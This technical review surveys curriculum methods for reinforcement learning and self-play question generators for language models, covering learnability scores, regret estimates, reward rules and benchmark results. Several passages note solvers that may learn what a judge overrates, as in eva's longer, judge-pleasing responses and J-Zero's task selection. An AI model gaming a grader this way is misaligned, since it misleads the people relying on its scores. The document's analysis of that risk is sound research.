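The comparison was mostly fair to the other methods. Rutherford and colleagues used 60 tuning runs for SFL, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL. In single-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, they also shortened SFL's training to compensate for its extra attempts. With four robots, they matched the number of updates instead, and an SFL run took 25 hours compared with 18 for ACCEL.

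Much of the improvement comes from the score. PLR and ACCEL did better with learnability than with maximum Monte Carlo, though not as well as SFL. Rutherford and colleagues tried other scores that are zero for levels that are never or always solved. Treating all levels in between as equally good did worse than p(1 − p), but still beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav, and PLR in XLand-Minigrid. Excluding levels that are never or always solved therefore accounts for a good part of the benefit. A score that is highest for rarely solved levels matched p(1 − p) in JaxNav but did badly in XLand-Minigrid, while one that favours nearly mastered levels had roughly the opposite pattern. In JaxNav, a score that peaks at a 60% solve rate did slightly better than one that peaks at 50%.

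Better regret estimates may make regret as effective as learnability. *TRACED*, which uses a different approximation of regret, performed about as well as SFL in JaxNav with several robots and consistently better than robust PLR, but that comparison stopped after 4,550 updates, a fifth of the original training length. Monette and colleagues suggest that exact regret beat learnability on the hardest Minigrid levels because it gives the solver and the generator exactly opposed goals.

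### Outcomes other than pass or fail

Rutherford and colleagues designed the score for deterministic environments in which an attempt either succeeds or fails. For other rewards they suggest the variance of the returns, but Monette and colleagues found that in several environments the returns also vary a lot on levels where the solver does very badly. Their generalised score therefore multiplies the standard deviation of the returns on a level, σ_level, by a bell curve centred on the average over all stored levels:

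score = σ_level · N(μ_level | μ, σ²).

Here μ_level is the solver's mean return on the level, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of μ_level across levels. If μ is 10, σ is 3, and returns are equally variable on two levels, a level with a mean return of 1 scores about 1% as much as one with a mean return of 10. In Craftax, SFL and NCC outperformed PLR when they used this score.

High variance does not always mean that the solver can improve. If a door in a maze opens by chance on half of all attempts, a perfect policy has a pass rate of 50%, and the maze keeps the maximum score. Tzannetos and colleagues' original formula, p(p* − p), would give it zero, but using the formula requires knowing that p* is 0.5. Knowing p* would not help with the T-mazes of the previous section. Each is fully solvable by itself, so p* is 1, and both have a learnability of 0.25 as long as the solver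 turns at random. SFL could therefore fill its store with T-mazes, much as robust PLR did.

### The cost of measuring pass rates

SFL needs millions of extra environment steps each time it refills its store. This was feasible for Rutherford and colleagues because their simulators run up to 25,000 levels in parallel on one graphics processor. In Minigrid, choosing the levels took 2.2 seconds per iteration, compared with 35 seconds for training on them. A slower simulator could make the same procedure impractical.

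Language models are slow to sample from, but many training methods already have them answer each question several times. Foster and colleagues' LILO takes advantage of this to select questions from an existing dataset. At every step it draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model answer each one eight times, and trains on the questions with the highest p(1 − p). Unlike SFL, it keeps no store of questions, because repeated training on the same ones led to severe overfitting.

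The table shows results for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. VinePPO is a version of PPO that estimates values from extra attempts instead of a value network. The last column gives the factor by which LILO cut the training steps needed to match ordinary training's best accuracy.

| Method and training questions | Test accuracy without LILO | With LILO | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
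| PPO, competition problems (MATH) | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5× |
| PPO, school problems (GSM8K) | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9× |
| VinePPO, competition problems | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2× |
| VinePPO, school problems | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3× |
| GRPO, mixed problems (ORZ57K) | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5× |

Training time falls less than the number of steps because sampling the additional answers makes each step longer. With PPO, a step went from 220 to 280 seconds, so a 2.5-fold reduction in steps made training about twice as fast. With VinePPO, which already samples hundreds of answers per question, a step took only 2.5% longer.

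### When the supply of frontier tasks runs out

Learnability scoring can only select from the tasks available. In Foster and colleagues' GSM8K runs with VinePPO, the model approached 95% accuracy on the training questions, and LILO had trouble finding questions that the model still sometimes got wrong. Doubling the number of candidate questions solved the problem for that run, but it would not help once the model had mastered the whole dataset.

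SFL has the opposite problem in large task spaces. It works if a few of its 5,000 random levels are on the frontier. If only one level in a million is on the frontier, a draw of 5,000 will contain none 99.5% of the time.

DiCode, by Mitsides and colleagues, uses a language model to write new Craftax levels and uses learnability to choose which existing levels to vary. It considers only levels that the solver completes at least half the time and whose existing variants the solver completes less than a quarter of the time. Among these, levels with higher learnability are more likely to be chosen. The language model then tries to write a variant that falls between what the solver can and cannot do.

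Craftax rewards simple activities such as eating and gathering materials, and solvers tended to do these instead of pursuing the level's goal. Pass rates therefore couldn't distinguish levels that the solver was ignoring from levels that were too hard. To fix this, Mitsides and colleagues added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the solver's current average return in the ordinary game.

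Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, measured how much a fresh supply of tasks matters. They trained language models on puzzles from programs with adjustable difficulty settings, such as the number of dice in a probability question. Their score for a problem with s correct answers in n attempts is

1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

They call this score regret, but like learnability, it gives D zero. Unlike learnability, it favours rarely solved problems. A problem solved in one of eight attempts scores 0.875, while one solved in four of eight scores 0.5. The score of a difficulty setting is the average over recent problems generated from it.

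The table gives accuracy on the dice questions after 500 training steps with a model of 4 billion parameters.

| How the difficulty settings were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed set, uniform choice | 31.9% |
| Fixed set, ranked by the score above | 31.2% |
| Fixed set, ranked by a learnability-based score (ACE-GRPO) | 33.2% |
| Ranked by the score above, with new random settings added | 33.5% |
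| Ranked by the score above, with small changes to existing settings | 62.5% |
| Full method (ranking, random settings and small changes) | 71.8% |

With a fixed set of settings, choosing by either score did little better than choosing uniformly. Adding random settings also barely helped, but making small changes to existing settings nearly doubled the accuracy, much as ACCEL's edits had helped in mazes. The ranking still mattered when the set could grow, since accuracy reached only 47.1% when Faro and colleagues made small changes to settings chosen uniformly instead of by score.

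## How question-writing language models are rewarded for difficulty

Faro and colleagues varied their puzzles by changing the settings of programs that people had written. A language model can also write the questions itself, and reinforcement learning can train it to write more useful ones. The difficulty score then becomes the generator's reward, and its exact shape matters more than when a method selects from existing tasks, which often requires only a ranking. Policy-gradient training also depends on the size of the reward differences between questions, and it pushes the generator towards the difficulty with the highest average reward.

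### One round of self-play

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model in both roles, with a different prompt for each. Its tasks concern short Python programs, and in the simplest kind the solver has to predict a program's output. One round runs as follows:

1. The generator reads a few of its earlier tasks, along with an instruction to produce something different, and writes a program and an input.
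2. A Python interpreter runs the program on that input. The task is valid if the program finishes without errors, uses no forbidden packages and gives the same output twice. That output becomes the reference answer.
3. The solver attempts the task k times, and the interpreter checks each answer.
4. The share of correct answers, p̂ = s/k, is the estimated pass rate.
5. A formula turns p̂ into the generator's reward. An invalid task earns −1.
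6. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. A policy-gradient update then trains the model in both roles.

The same programs also supply two other kinds of task. The solver may have to find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

Later systems keep this loop but get the reference answer from a different source. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the generator writes mathematics problems, which an interpreter cannot check, so the reference answer is a pseudo-label, the most common of the solver's ten answers. The generator and solver start as copies of the same model and train in turn. The generator trains for 5 steps against a frozen solver, then writes 8,000 questions. The solver trains for 15 steps on the questions for which three to seven of its ten answers matched the pseudo-label.

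*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) also uses majority votes for arithmetic and algebra. For programming problems, the generator writes five unit tests along with the question. The only human input is a prompt that names the topic.

In both systems, p̂ measures how often the solver's answers agree with each other, not how often they are correct. R-Zero's pseudo-labels became less accurate as training went on.

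Two other systems draw on outside text. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave the generator a document to base a question and its answer on, and the solver had to answer without seeing the document. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) trained both the generator and the solver to use a search engine, and the generator had to support its questions and answers with passages it had found.

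Rewarding a generator this way takes a lot of compute because the solver has to attempt every question several times. If the generator trains with GRPO, it also has to write several questions for each prompt. With four questions and four attempts at each, one prompt takes 4 + 16 = 20 runs. Yue and colleagues cut this to six by having the generator write one question per prompt and the solver attempt it five times. They compare the question's reward with the rewards of other questions that need the same number of search steps.

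### The rules and what they pay

With s correct answers out of k, the five generator rewards are:

- **Absolute Zero:** 1 − p̂ if 0 < p̂ < 1, and 0 otherwise.
- **R-Zero:** 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, minus a penalty for repetition, with a minimum of 0.
- **Self-Questioning Language Models:** 0 if the solver's answers are all the same or all different, and 1 otherwise.
- **SPICE:** exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), where v = p̂(1 − p̂) is the variance of the right-or-wrong results. An invalid question earns −0.1.
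- **Dr. Zero:** (k − s)/(k − 1) if 0 < s < k, and 0 otherwise, plus a reward for correct format.

For programming problems, Chen and colleagues use a slightly different rule, in which the question-writing model gets a reward of 1 if the solver's program passes some but not all of the unit tests.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) adapted Absolute Zero's rule to a model that plants bugs in real software and then repairs them. A valid bug earns 1 − 1.8p̂ if the solver sometimes fixes it, and −0.8 if the solver always or never does.

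The table gives each rule's reward when the solver makes eight attempts, leaving out the repetition penalty and the format reward. The last row is learnability, multiplied by four so that its maximum is also 1.

| Rule | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Dr. Zero | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | −0.8 | 0.775 | 0.1 | −0.575 | −0.8 |
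| R-Zero | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SPICE | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4p̂(1 − p̂) | 0 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |

For R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models, the columns count how many of the eight answers match the most common one. This count is never 0, because the most common answer matches itself. A count of 1 means that all eight answers were different.

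The first three rules differ only by a scaling factor and a constant. Dr. Zero multiplies Absolute Zero's reward by k/(k − 1), so that a single success earns 1. Self-play SWE-RL multiplies it by 1.8 and subtracts 0.8, which changes how the reward for a bug of badly judged difficulty compares with the reward for an invalid bug, but not which difficulty is rewarded most. Absolute Zero describes its rule as rewarding tasks of moderate difficulty the most, but the formula gives the highest reward to a question that the solver answers correctly only once.

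Absolute Zero uses the formula that Faro and colleagues call regret, so it too gives no reward for a hard but solvable question like maze D. R-Zero and SPICE belong with learnability, since both rewards peak at a pass rate of one half. SPICE's curve is flatter near the peak, where three correct answers out of eight earn 0.99, compared with 0.75 under R-Zero's rule.

Huang and colleagues justify aiming for one half with a bound from earlier work. They say the distance between the solver's policy and the optimal one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a constant that controls how random the optimal policy is. This bound is largest at p = 0.5, but that is a weak reason to prefer this target, because the distance itself may peak elsewhere.

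Both kinds of rule are still in use. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes 1 − p̂ with the same cut-offs as a common difficulty reward. *Evolve on Graph* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a generator of questions about knowledge graphs according to the variance of the solver's scores.

### What sampling does to the target

The generator never earns a reward for the true pass rate, only for an estimate from a few attempts. Let the true rate be p. Without its cut-offs, Absolute Zero's rule would pay 1 − p on average. The cut-off at zero takes away the reward of 1 that a question would otherwise earn when all k attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. The cut-off at one changes nothing, because 1 − p̂ is already zero there. The expected reward is therefore

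E[reward] = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^k.

Setting the derivative to zero gives k(1 − p)^(k−1) = 1, so the most profitable pass rate is

p* = 1 − k^(−1/(k−1)).

This is about 0.33 for five attempts, 0.26 for eight, 0.17 for sixteen and 0.06 for 64. Increasing the number of attempts to get more accurate estimates therefore also pushes the generator towards harder questions. Dr. Zero makes five attempts, so its target is about 0.33. Self-play SWE-RL makes eight, and Wei and colleagues report an optimum of around 0.2. They also show that a reward of the form p̂^a(1 − p̂)^b has its optimum near a/(a + b). Learnability, with a = b = 1, therefore keeps its target of one half however many attempts the solver makes.

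The next table shows expected rewards for eight attempts at a question, where each answer is either right or wrong. The last row is a threshold rule that gives a reward of 1 whenever the attempts include both right and wrong answers.

| Rule | p = 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| R-Zero | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
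| SPICE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Threshold | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

Under Absolute Zero's rule, a question that the solver answers correctly 5% of the time earns a slightly higher reward than one it answers correctly 75% of the time. The threshold's expected reward is the probability that a group of eight attempts gives GRPO any training signal. Across most of the difficulty range, the threshold reward would not push a generator toward easier or harder questions.

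Individual rewards are much noisier than these averages. All eight attempts at a question with p = 0.05 fail 66% of the time, and the reward under Absolute Zero's rule is then zero, the same as for an unsolvable question. Otherwise, the reward is usually 0.875. With 64 attempts, the chance that all fail drops to about 4%, but the solver has to do eight times as much work.

Estimating the pass rate from sampled attempts also flattens the peak of the reward curve. With eight attempts, any question with a pass rate between about 16% and 39% earns an average reward within 10% of Absolute Zero's maximum, so the generator gets little guidance about difficulty within that range.

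### What the systems achieved

Zhao and colleagues scored models by averaging their results on coding and mathematics benchmarks. Absolute Zero raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, from 40.2 to 50.4. Its coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6 and its mathematics average from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all the training tasks were about programs. The best comparable model trained on human-collected questions used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6.

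Larger models gained more. The 3-billion-parameter coding model improved by 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter one by 13.2. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different model family, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from reinforcement learning on existing problems.

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on seven mathematics benchmarks. They also trained solvers on questions from an untrained generator, to separate the effect of training the generator from that of practising on generated questions.

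| Model | Before training | With untrained generator | With trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, training the generator accounts for 4.9 of the 7.4 points gained, but for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, most of the gain came from the untrained generator. The trained solvers also improved on general reasoning questions, where Qwen3-4B-Base's average rose from 26.34 to 31.15. These figures come from three rounds of training, and a fourth round made the 4-billion-parameter model worse.

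Other researchers found smaller gains when they reran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the average over the same seven benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 45.0. More than half of that gain came from the school math problems of GSM8K. The untrained model scored 72.6 on GSM8K in their tests, compared with 87.8 in Huang and colleagues' tests. The rerun in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* came closer to the original, gaining 8.0 points on five of the benchmarks compared with 9.1. Differences in how the teams ran the benchmarks probably explain part of the gap, but the original figures may still overstate what R-Zero adds.

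Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations and from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming problems. The arithmetic generator began with questions such as 563 + 247 − 189, and by step 20 it was writing 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The generator gets the same reward for every question that is neither too easy nor too hard, so questions can get harder without a reward that favours harder ones.

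Chen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded only for putting the answer in the right format. This raised accuracy to 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations. The multiplication result therefore depends mostly on self-play, but about 70% of the improvement on equations could have come from learning the format.

SPICE raised the average over eleven mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.9 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 43.0 to 48.7 for Qwen3-8B-Base. When Liu and colleagues instead used a 32-billion-parameter generator without training it, the two solvers reached only 43.0 and 45.6. At least for these models, a small generator that adapts to the solver was thus more useful than a stronger one that does not.

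Dr. Zero's solvers answer factual questions with a search engine. Across seven benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter version gave exactly the right answer 32.6% of the time. Search-R1, which trains on human-written questions and answers, scored 32.7%. At 7 billion parameters, Dr. Zero scored 37.2% and Search-R1 38.4%. When Yue and colleagues gave two of the earlier systems access to search, R-Zero scored 25.6% and Self-Questioning Language Models 23.3% with the smaller model. These results compare entire training systems, so they don't show whether Dr. Zero's difficulty reward caused the differences. Dr. Zero's performance levelled off after two or three rounds, and the larger model lost about a point in the third.

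### How much comes from the difficulty reward

Several experiments suggest that the difficulty reward explains only a modest part of these results. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of Absolute Zero one at a time, using the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version of Absolute Zero | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Solver trained, generator only prompted | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
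| Generator not shown its earlier tasks | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No program-writing tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Output prediction only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

Training the generator added 1.4 points, while showing it earlier tasks and asking for something different added 3.0. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training one model for two roles may cause interference, which would hide some of the benefit of training the generator.

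R-Zero shows a similar dependence on variety. Its repetition penalty groups the questions in a batch by how much wording they share, and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in it. If 32 of 128 questions are near-copies of one another, each of them loses 0.25. Huang and colleagues removed this penalty and, separately, the filter that keeps questions with three to seven matching answers:

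| Version of R-Zero (Qwen3-4B-Base) | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 49.07 | 31.15 |
| Without repetition penalty | 45.76 | 28.73 |
| Without filter | 47.35 | 26.69 |

(The full system's mathematics score is 0.86 lower here than in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why.) Without the repetition penalty, the generator was rewarded only for difficulty, and the solver did only slightly better than the 45.01 it had reached with an untrained generator.

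Removing the filter hurt performance most outside mathematics. Huang and colleagues think the filter also removes badly worded questions, since very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or its pseudo-label is wrong. The result does not show how much of the benefit comes from selecting for difficulty and how much from removing bad questions.

Wei and colleagues ran the most direct test, using a 32-billion-parameter model. Their full system fixed 10.4 percentage points more of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified than the starting model did, and it outperformed training on human-written problem descriptions. But when they replaced the generator's reward with +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, the results were almost as good.

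They suggest that one noisy number gives the generator too little information about what made a bug hard, and argue that questions that are too easy or too hard waste computing time without harming the solver. The generator's instructions had a clearer effect. When prompted only to introduce bugs, the model tended to make one-line changes that taught the solver little. It produced more useful bugs when instructed to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes.

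### Whether the target should be harder or easier

Liu and colleagues compared four reward rules inside SPICE, keeping the model and the rest of the training the same. Their threshold rule gives a reward of 1 for any pass rate other than 0% or 100%.

| Generator reward | General reasoning | Mathematics | Overall, as reported | Overall, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 35.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
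| R-Zero | 33.9 | 50.0 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Threshold | 31.6 | 48.6 | 41.4 | 42.4 |
| Absolute Zero | 30.8 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 41.9 |

The two rules that aim for a 50% pass rate did best in both subjects, but the reported overall scores probably exaggerate their lead. An overall score should be the average over seven mathematics and four general benchmarks, so the last column recalculates it from the two subject averages with those weights. This reduces SPICE's lead over Absolute Zero's rule from 4.2 points to 3.0.

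Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found by contrast that lowering the target difficulty hurt Absolute Zero. When they replaced its reward with 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, which is highest at a pass rate of one half rather than at a lower one, final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's gains must come mainly from parts of the system other than this reward.

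Differences in the quality of the reference answers may explain the disagreement. Absolute Zero gets its answers by running Python, so a low pass rate usually means the task is hard. In SPICE, the generator takes the answer from a document, so a low pass rate may also mean the reference answer is bad. A rule that rewards rare successes most would then favour faulty questions as well as hard ones. Neither experiment tests this explanation. Chae and colleagues studied only one system and models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a 2% difference could also be due to chance.

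The questions became harder during training in both systems. Chae and colleagues took 800 output-prediction tasks from different stages of an Absolute Zero run and had both the trained 7-billion-parameter model and the model it started from answer each task eight times. Tasks from later in training had lower pass rates and drew longer answers. Liu and colleagues tested later versions of SPICE's generator against a frozen early solver, whose pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they froze the generator instead, later solvers raised the pass rate from 55% to 85%.

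Chae and colleagues also found that the model's entropy fell during training, meaning its outputs became less varied. Entropy was higher in the generator role than in the solver role. In the 3-billion-parameter model, entropy stayed higher when the generator role was not updated. Training the generator may therefore reduce the variety that proved valuable in the ablations of Absolute Zero and R-Zero.

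Harder questions did not clearly extend the range of problems the solver could answer. Chae and colleagues measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, on coding and mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better than their base models when given few attempts. With many attempts the base models did better, but that difference was not statistically significant. Self-play seems mainly to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. This fits with a reward that gives the generator nothing for a question the solver never gets right.

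## Regret estimates for language models: reward gaps in place of pass rates

The rewards in the previous section all count right answers, but many requests to language models, such as writing an email or giving travel advice, have no right answer, only better and worse ones. Developers usually grade these responses with a *reward model*, a network that learns from comparisons between responses to give each one a number, or with another language model acting as judge. Scores on a continuous scale don't provide a pass rate, so a generator needs another way to tell that a prompt is neither hopeless nor already mastered.

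Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, used the gap between the solver's best response to a prompt and its other responses. One round of their method, eva, runs as follows:

1. The solver writes six responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and a fixed reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm computes each prompt's gap, which is the highest score minus the lowest.
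3. It draws a quarter of the prompts, with probabilities proportional to the gap.
4. A language model rewrites these in several steps, for example by adding a constraint or changing the topic.
5. The new training set consists of 80% rewritten prompts and 20% original ones.
6. The solver writes six responses to each new prompt. A preference method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the highest-scoring response relative to the lowest-scoring one.

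Ye and colleagues expected direct gradient ascent on regret to be unstable, so eva selects and edits prompts, as ACCEL selects and edits mazes, instead of training the generator. A second version, for online reinforcement learning, rewrites prompts after every batch and subtracts the average score instead of the lowest.

### The best of six as the antagonist

The online version of eva computes PAIRED's regret estimate from a single solver:

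gap(x) = max r(x, yᵢ) − mean r(x, yᵢ),

where x is the prompt, y₁ to y₆ are the responses and r is the reward model's score. The luckiest response takes the antagonist's place.

The table applies this to four prompts that correspond to the four mazes, with scores from 0 to 10. True regret is the best possible score minus the solver's average.

| Prompt | Scores of six responses | Best possible | True regret | Best − average | Best − worst |
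|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no good response exists | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: mastered | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: uneven | 3, 3, 4, 4, 8, 8 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| D: good response exists, never yet written | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is largest for C and close to C's true regret. D has the highest true regret but scores zero, because the gap reflects only rewards the current solver can already reach by sampling. If a seventh response to D scored 8, the best-minus-average gap would jump from 0 to about 5, even though the prompt and solver were unchanged.

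Ye and colleagues acknowledge this bias and argue that it shrinks as the solver approaches the optimal policy. That helps little with prompt D as long as every response to it scores 2. Training is more likely to reach D through easier prompts, as with ACCEL's edited mazes.

When answers are scored only 1 for right or 0 for wrong, these gaps reduce to rules from the previous section. The best score minus the average becomes Absolute Zero's reward, and the best score minus the worst becomes the threshold rule.

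### What eva achieved

Ye and colleagues tested eva on Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter Google model. They measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 compares the model's responses to 500 difficult user requests with those of a reference model. One round of DPO on human-written prompts raised the win rate from 41.3% to 51.6%. A second round with eva raised it to 60.1%, about the same as a second round on 10,000 new human-written prompts (59.8%). With three other preference methods, eva beat new human-written prompts by 1.2 to 6.1 points.

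In online training with RLOO, a policy-gradient method, eva reached 57.3% with 10,000 prompts, compared with 52.6% for ordinary training. With 30,000 prompts, all taken or rewritten from the original 10,000, it reached 62.4%, close to the 62.7% that ordinary training reached with 60,000 human-written prompts. Both scores were above the one listed in 2024 for the much larger Claude 3 Opus.

The next table shows how much of the DPO result depends on the gap. AlpacaEval 2.0 also uses a model to judge responses, and its win rate here is corrected for the judge's preference for long ones.

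| Second round of training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 55.01% |
| High-gap prompts, not rewritten | 55.3% | 54.22% |
| Rewritten, chosen uniformly | 57.5% | 53.43% |
| Rewritten, low gap favoured | 52.3% | 53.84% |
| Rewritten, high variance favoured | 54.8% | 54.58% |
| Rewritten, high average score favoured | 58.5% | 55.01% |
| Rewritten, low average score favoured | 56.7% | 55.04% |
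| Rewritten, best − average | 60.0% | 56.01% |
| Rewritten, best − second best | 60.0% | 55.96% |
| Rewritten, best − worst (default) | 60.1% | 55.35% |

About 70% of the improvement on Arena-Hard came from a second round of training on rewritten prompts chosen without any score. Choosing by the reward gap added 2.6 points, not much more than the sampling error of a 500-prompt test. Favouring low-gap prompts removed almost all of the benefit, which is stronger evidence that the gap matters.

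The poor result for variance is odd, since variance is the direct counterpart of learnability. Ye and colleagues report that it correlates only weakly with the gap. For six scores, however, the standard deviation is always between 29% and 50% of the distance from best to worst, so the two measures should rank prompts similarly. The weighting may explain part of the difference, because variance grows with the square of the gap and sampling in proportion to it concentrates training on a few extreme prompts. Always taking the highest-gap prompts instead of sampling also did slightly worse (59.5%).

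The gains are also narrower than they appear from the Arena-Hard figures. After the DPO round with eva, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval barely changed, and average response length on Arena-Hard grew from 651 to 733. Accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems went from 24.6% to 24.3%. In this experiment, eva made responses more appealing to a judge without making the model better at problems with checkable answers. The online version of eva improved the length-corrected win rate from 54.2% to 61.0% with 30,000 prompts.

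### When the grader is noisy

Errors in the reward model can produce a wide gap even when the solver's responses don't differ in quality. Suppose six responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best and worst scores will differ by about 2.5 points on average. Prompts A, B and D would then all get gaps of around 2.5 instead of 0, and the gap would no longer filter out hopeless or mastered prompts.

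The reward gap also doesn't distinguish real differences in quality from grading errors. A prompt whose responses vary in quality by 1 point, with grading errors of 0.3, has the same expected gap as one whose responses vary by 0.3, with errors of 1. On the second prompt, the top-scoring response that DPO reinforces is mostly the one that the reward model overrated. Sampling more responses makes this worse, because with errors of 1 the expected gap among sixteen equally good responses rises to 3.5. Scoring each response again doesn't help if the reward model always gives the same text the same score.

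Ye and colleagues set this problem aside by treating the reward model as an oracle, although they warn that inaccurate rewards could reinforce biases or hallucinations. Their low-gap experiment partly addresses it, because if gaps were mostly noise, it should not have mattered whether eva favoured high or low ones. Replacing the default 8-billion-parameter reward model with a better one of 27 billion raised the AlpacaEval result from 55.35% to 56.12%, but Arena-Hard only from 60.1% to 60.3%.

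Over three rounds of eva, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 60.1% to 62.0% and then 62.2%. Ye and colleagues list several possible reasons for the slowdown, including that the rewritten prompts move away from the ones the reward model was trained on. They propose continuing to train the reward model alongside the solver, but leave this to future work.

### Training the judge: J-Zero

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tried that remedy in *J-Zero*. Their generator's reward is 1 minus the judge's average score for the solver's responses, less a penalty for repetition. This is minimax generation again, and it rewards A as much as D. To limit this problem, the trained generator writes a large pool of tasks, and the solver trains only on those where the judge's scores have the highest standard deviation. The standard deviation therefore stands in for regret when selecting tasks, but it is not part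 of the generator's reward.

After each round, the judge trains on pairs of responses that are ranked without using its own scores. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer is ranked above the generator's because only the solver has been trained to answer tasks. In the other, the generator splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the combined answer is ranked above the one the solver gives without the split.

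Chu and colleagues tested the system on 11 benchmarks with checkable results and three without. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Method | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| J-Zero with frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. A version with a frozen judge improved about as fast as J-Zero for three rounds and then levelled off, which supports retraining the judge. But the frozen-judge version still achieved most of J-Zero's gain on both sets of benchmarks. Part of J-Zero's lead over R-Zero and G-Zero probably comes from having a judge at all, because its judge starts as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model and the other two have none.

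The labels on the new training pairs were also noisy. Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 which response in each pair was better. Its choices matched the first kind of label 87.9% of the time at the start, but this later fell to about 66%. For the combined answers, the match rate was 21.1% in the first round and stayed below 50% until the fourth, before reaching 70–80%. Most of the early labels for the combined answers therefore favored the wrong response. Removing these pairs still lowered both averages, to 53.20 and 18.71.

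Retraining can correct some of the judge's errors, but the selection step still tends to pick tasks on which the judge is erratic. Chu and colleagues justify this step by proving that the variance of a task's rewards sets a lower bound on the expected improvement from training on it. Those rewards are the judge's scores, so the solver may improve by learning what the judge overrates.

### Removing the judge: G-Zero

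Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, avoid grading altogether. Their generator writes a request together with a hint, and its reward depends on how much the hint changes the solver's view of its own unaided answer. The score, called Hint-δ, is an average over the tokens of that answer:

δ = average of [log P(token | request) − log P(token | request and hint)].

If a hint lowers the typical token's probability from 0.50 to 0.40, δ is log(0.50/0.40), or about 0.22. A hint that contains nothing new to the solver leaves δ near zero. The generator also receives a penalty for hints over 200 characters and for requests that resemble others in the batch.

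The solver then answers each request with and without the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answer when it sees only the request. Huang and colleagues keep only the pairs in the lower half of the δ range for this training. They suspect that the highest values often come from hints that give the answer away, and that training on answers so unlike the solver's own would be unstable. The generator therefore learns to maximise δ, although the solver does not train on the pairs where δ is highest.

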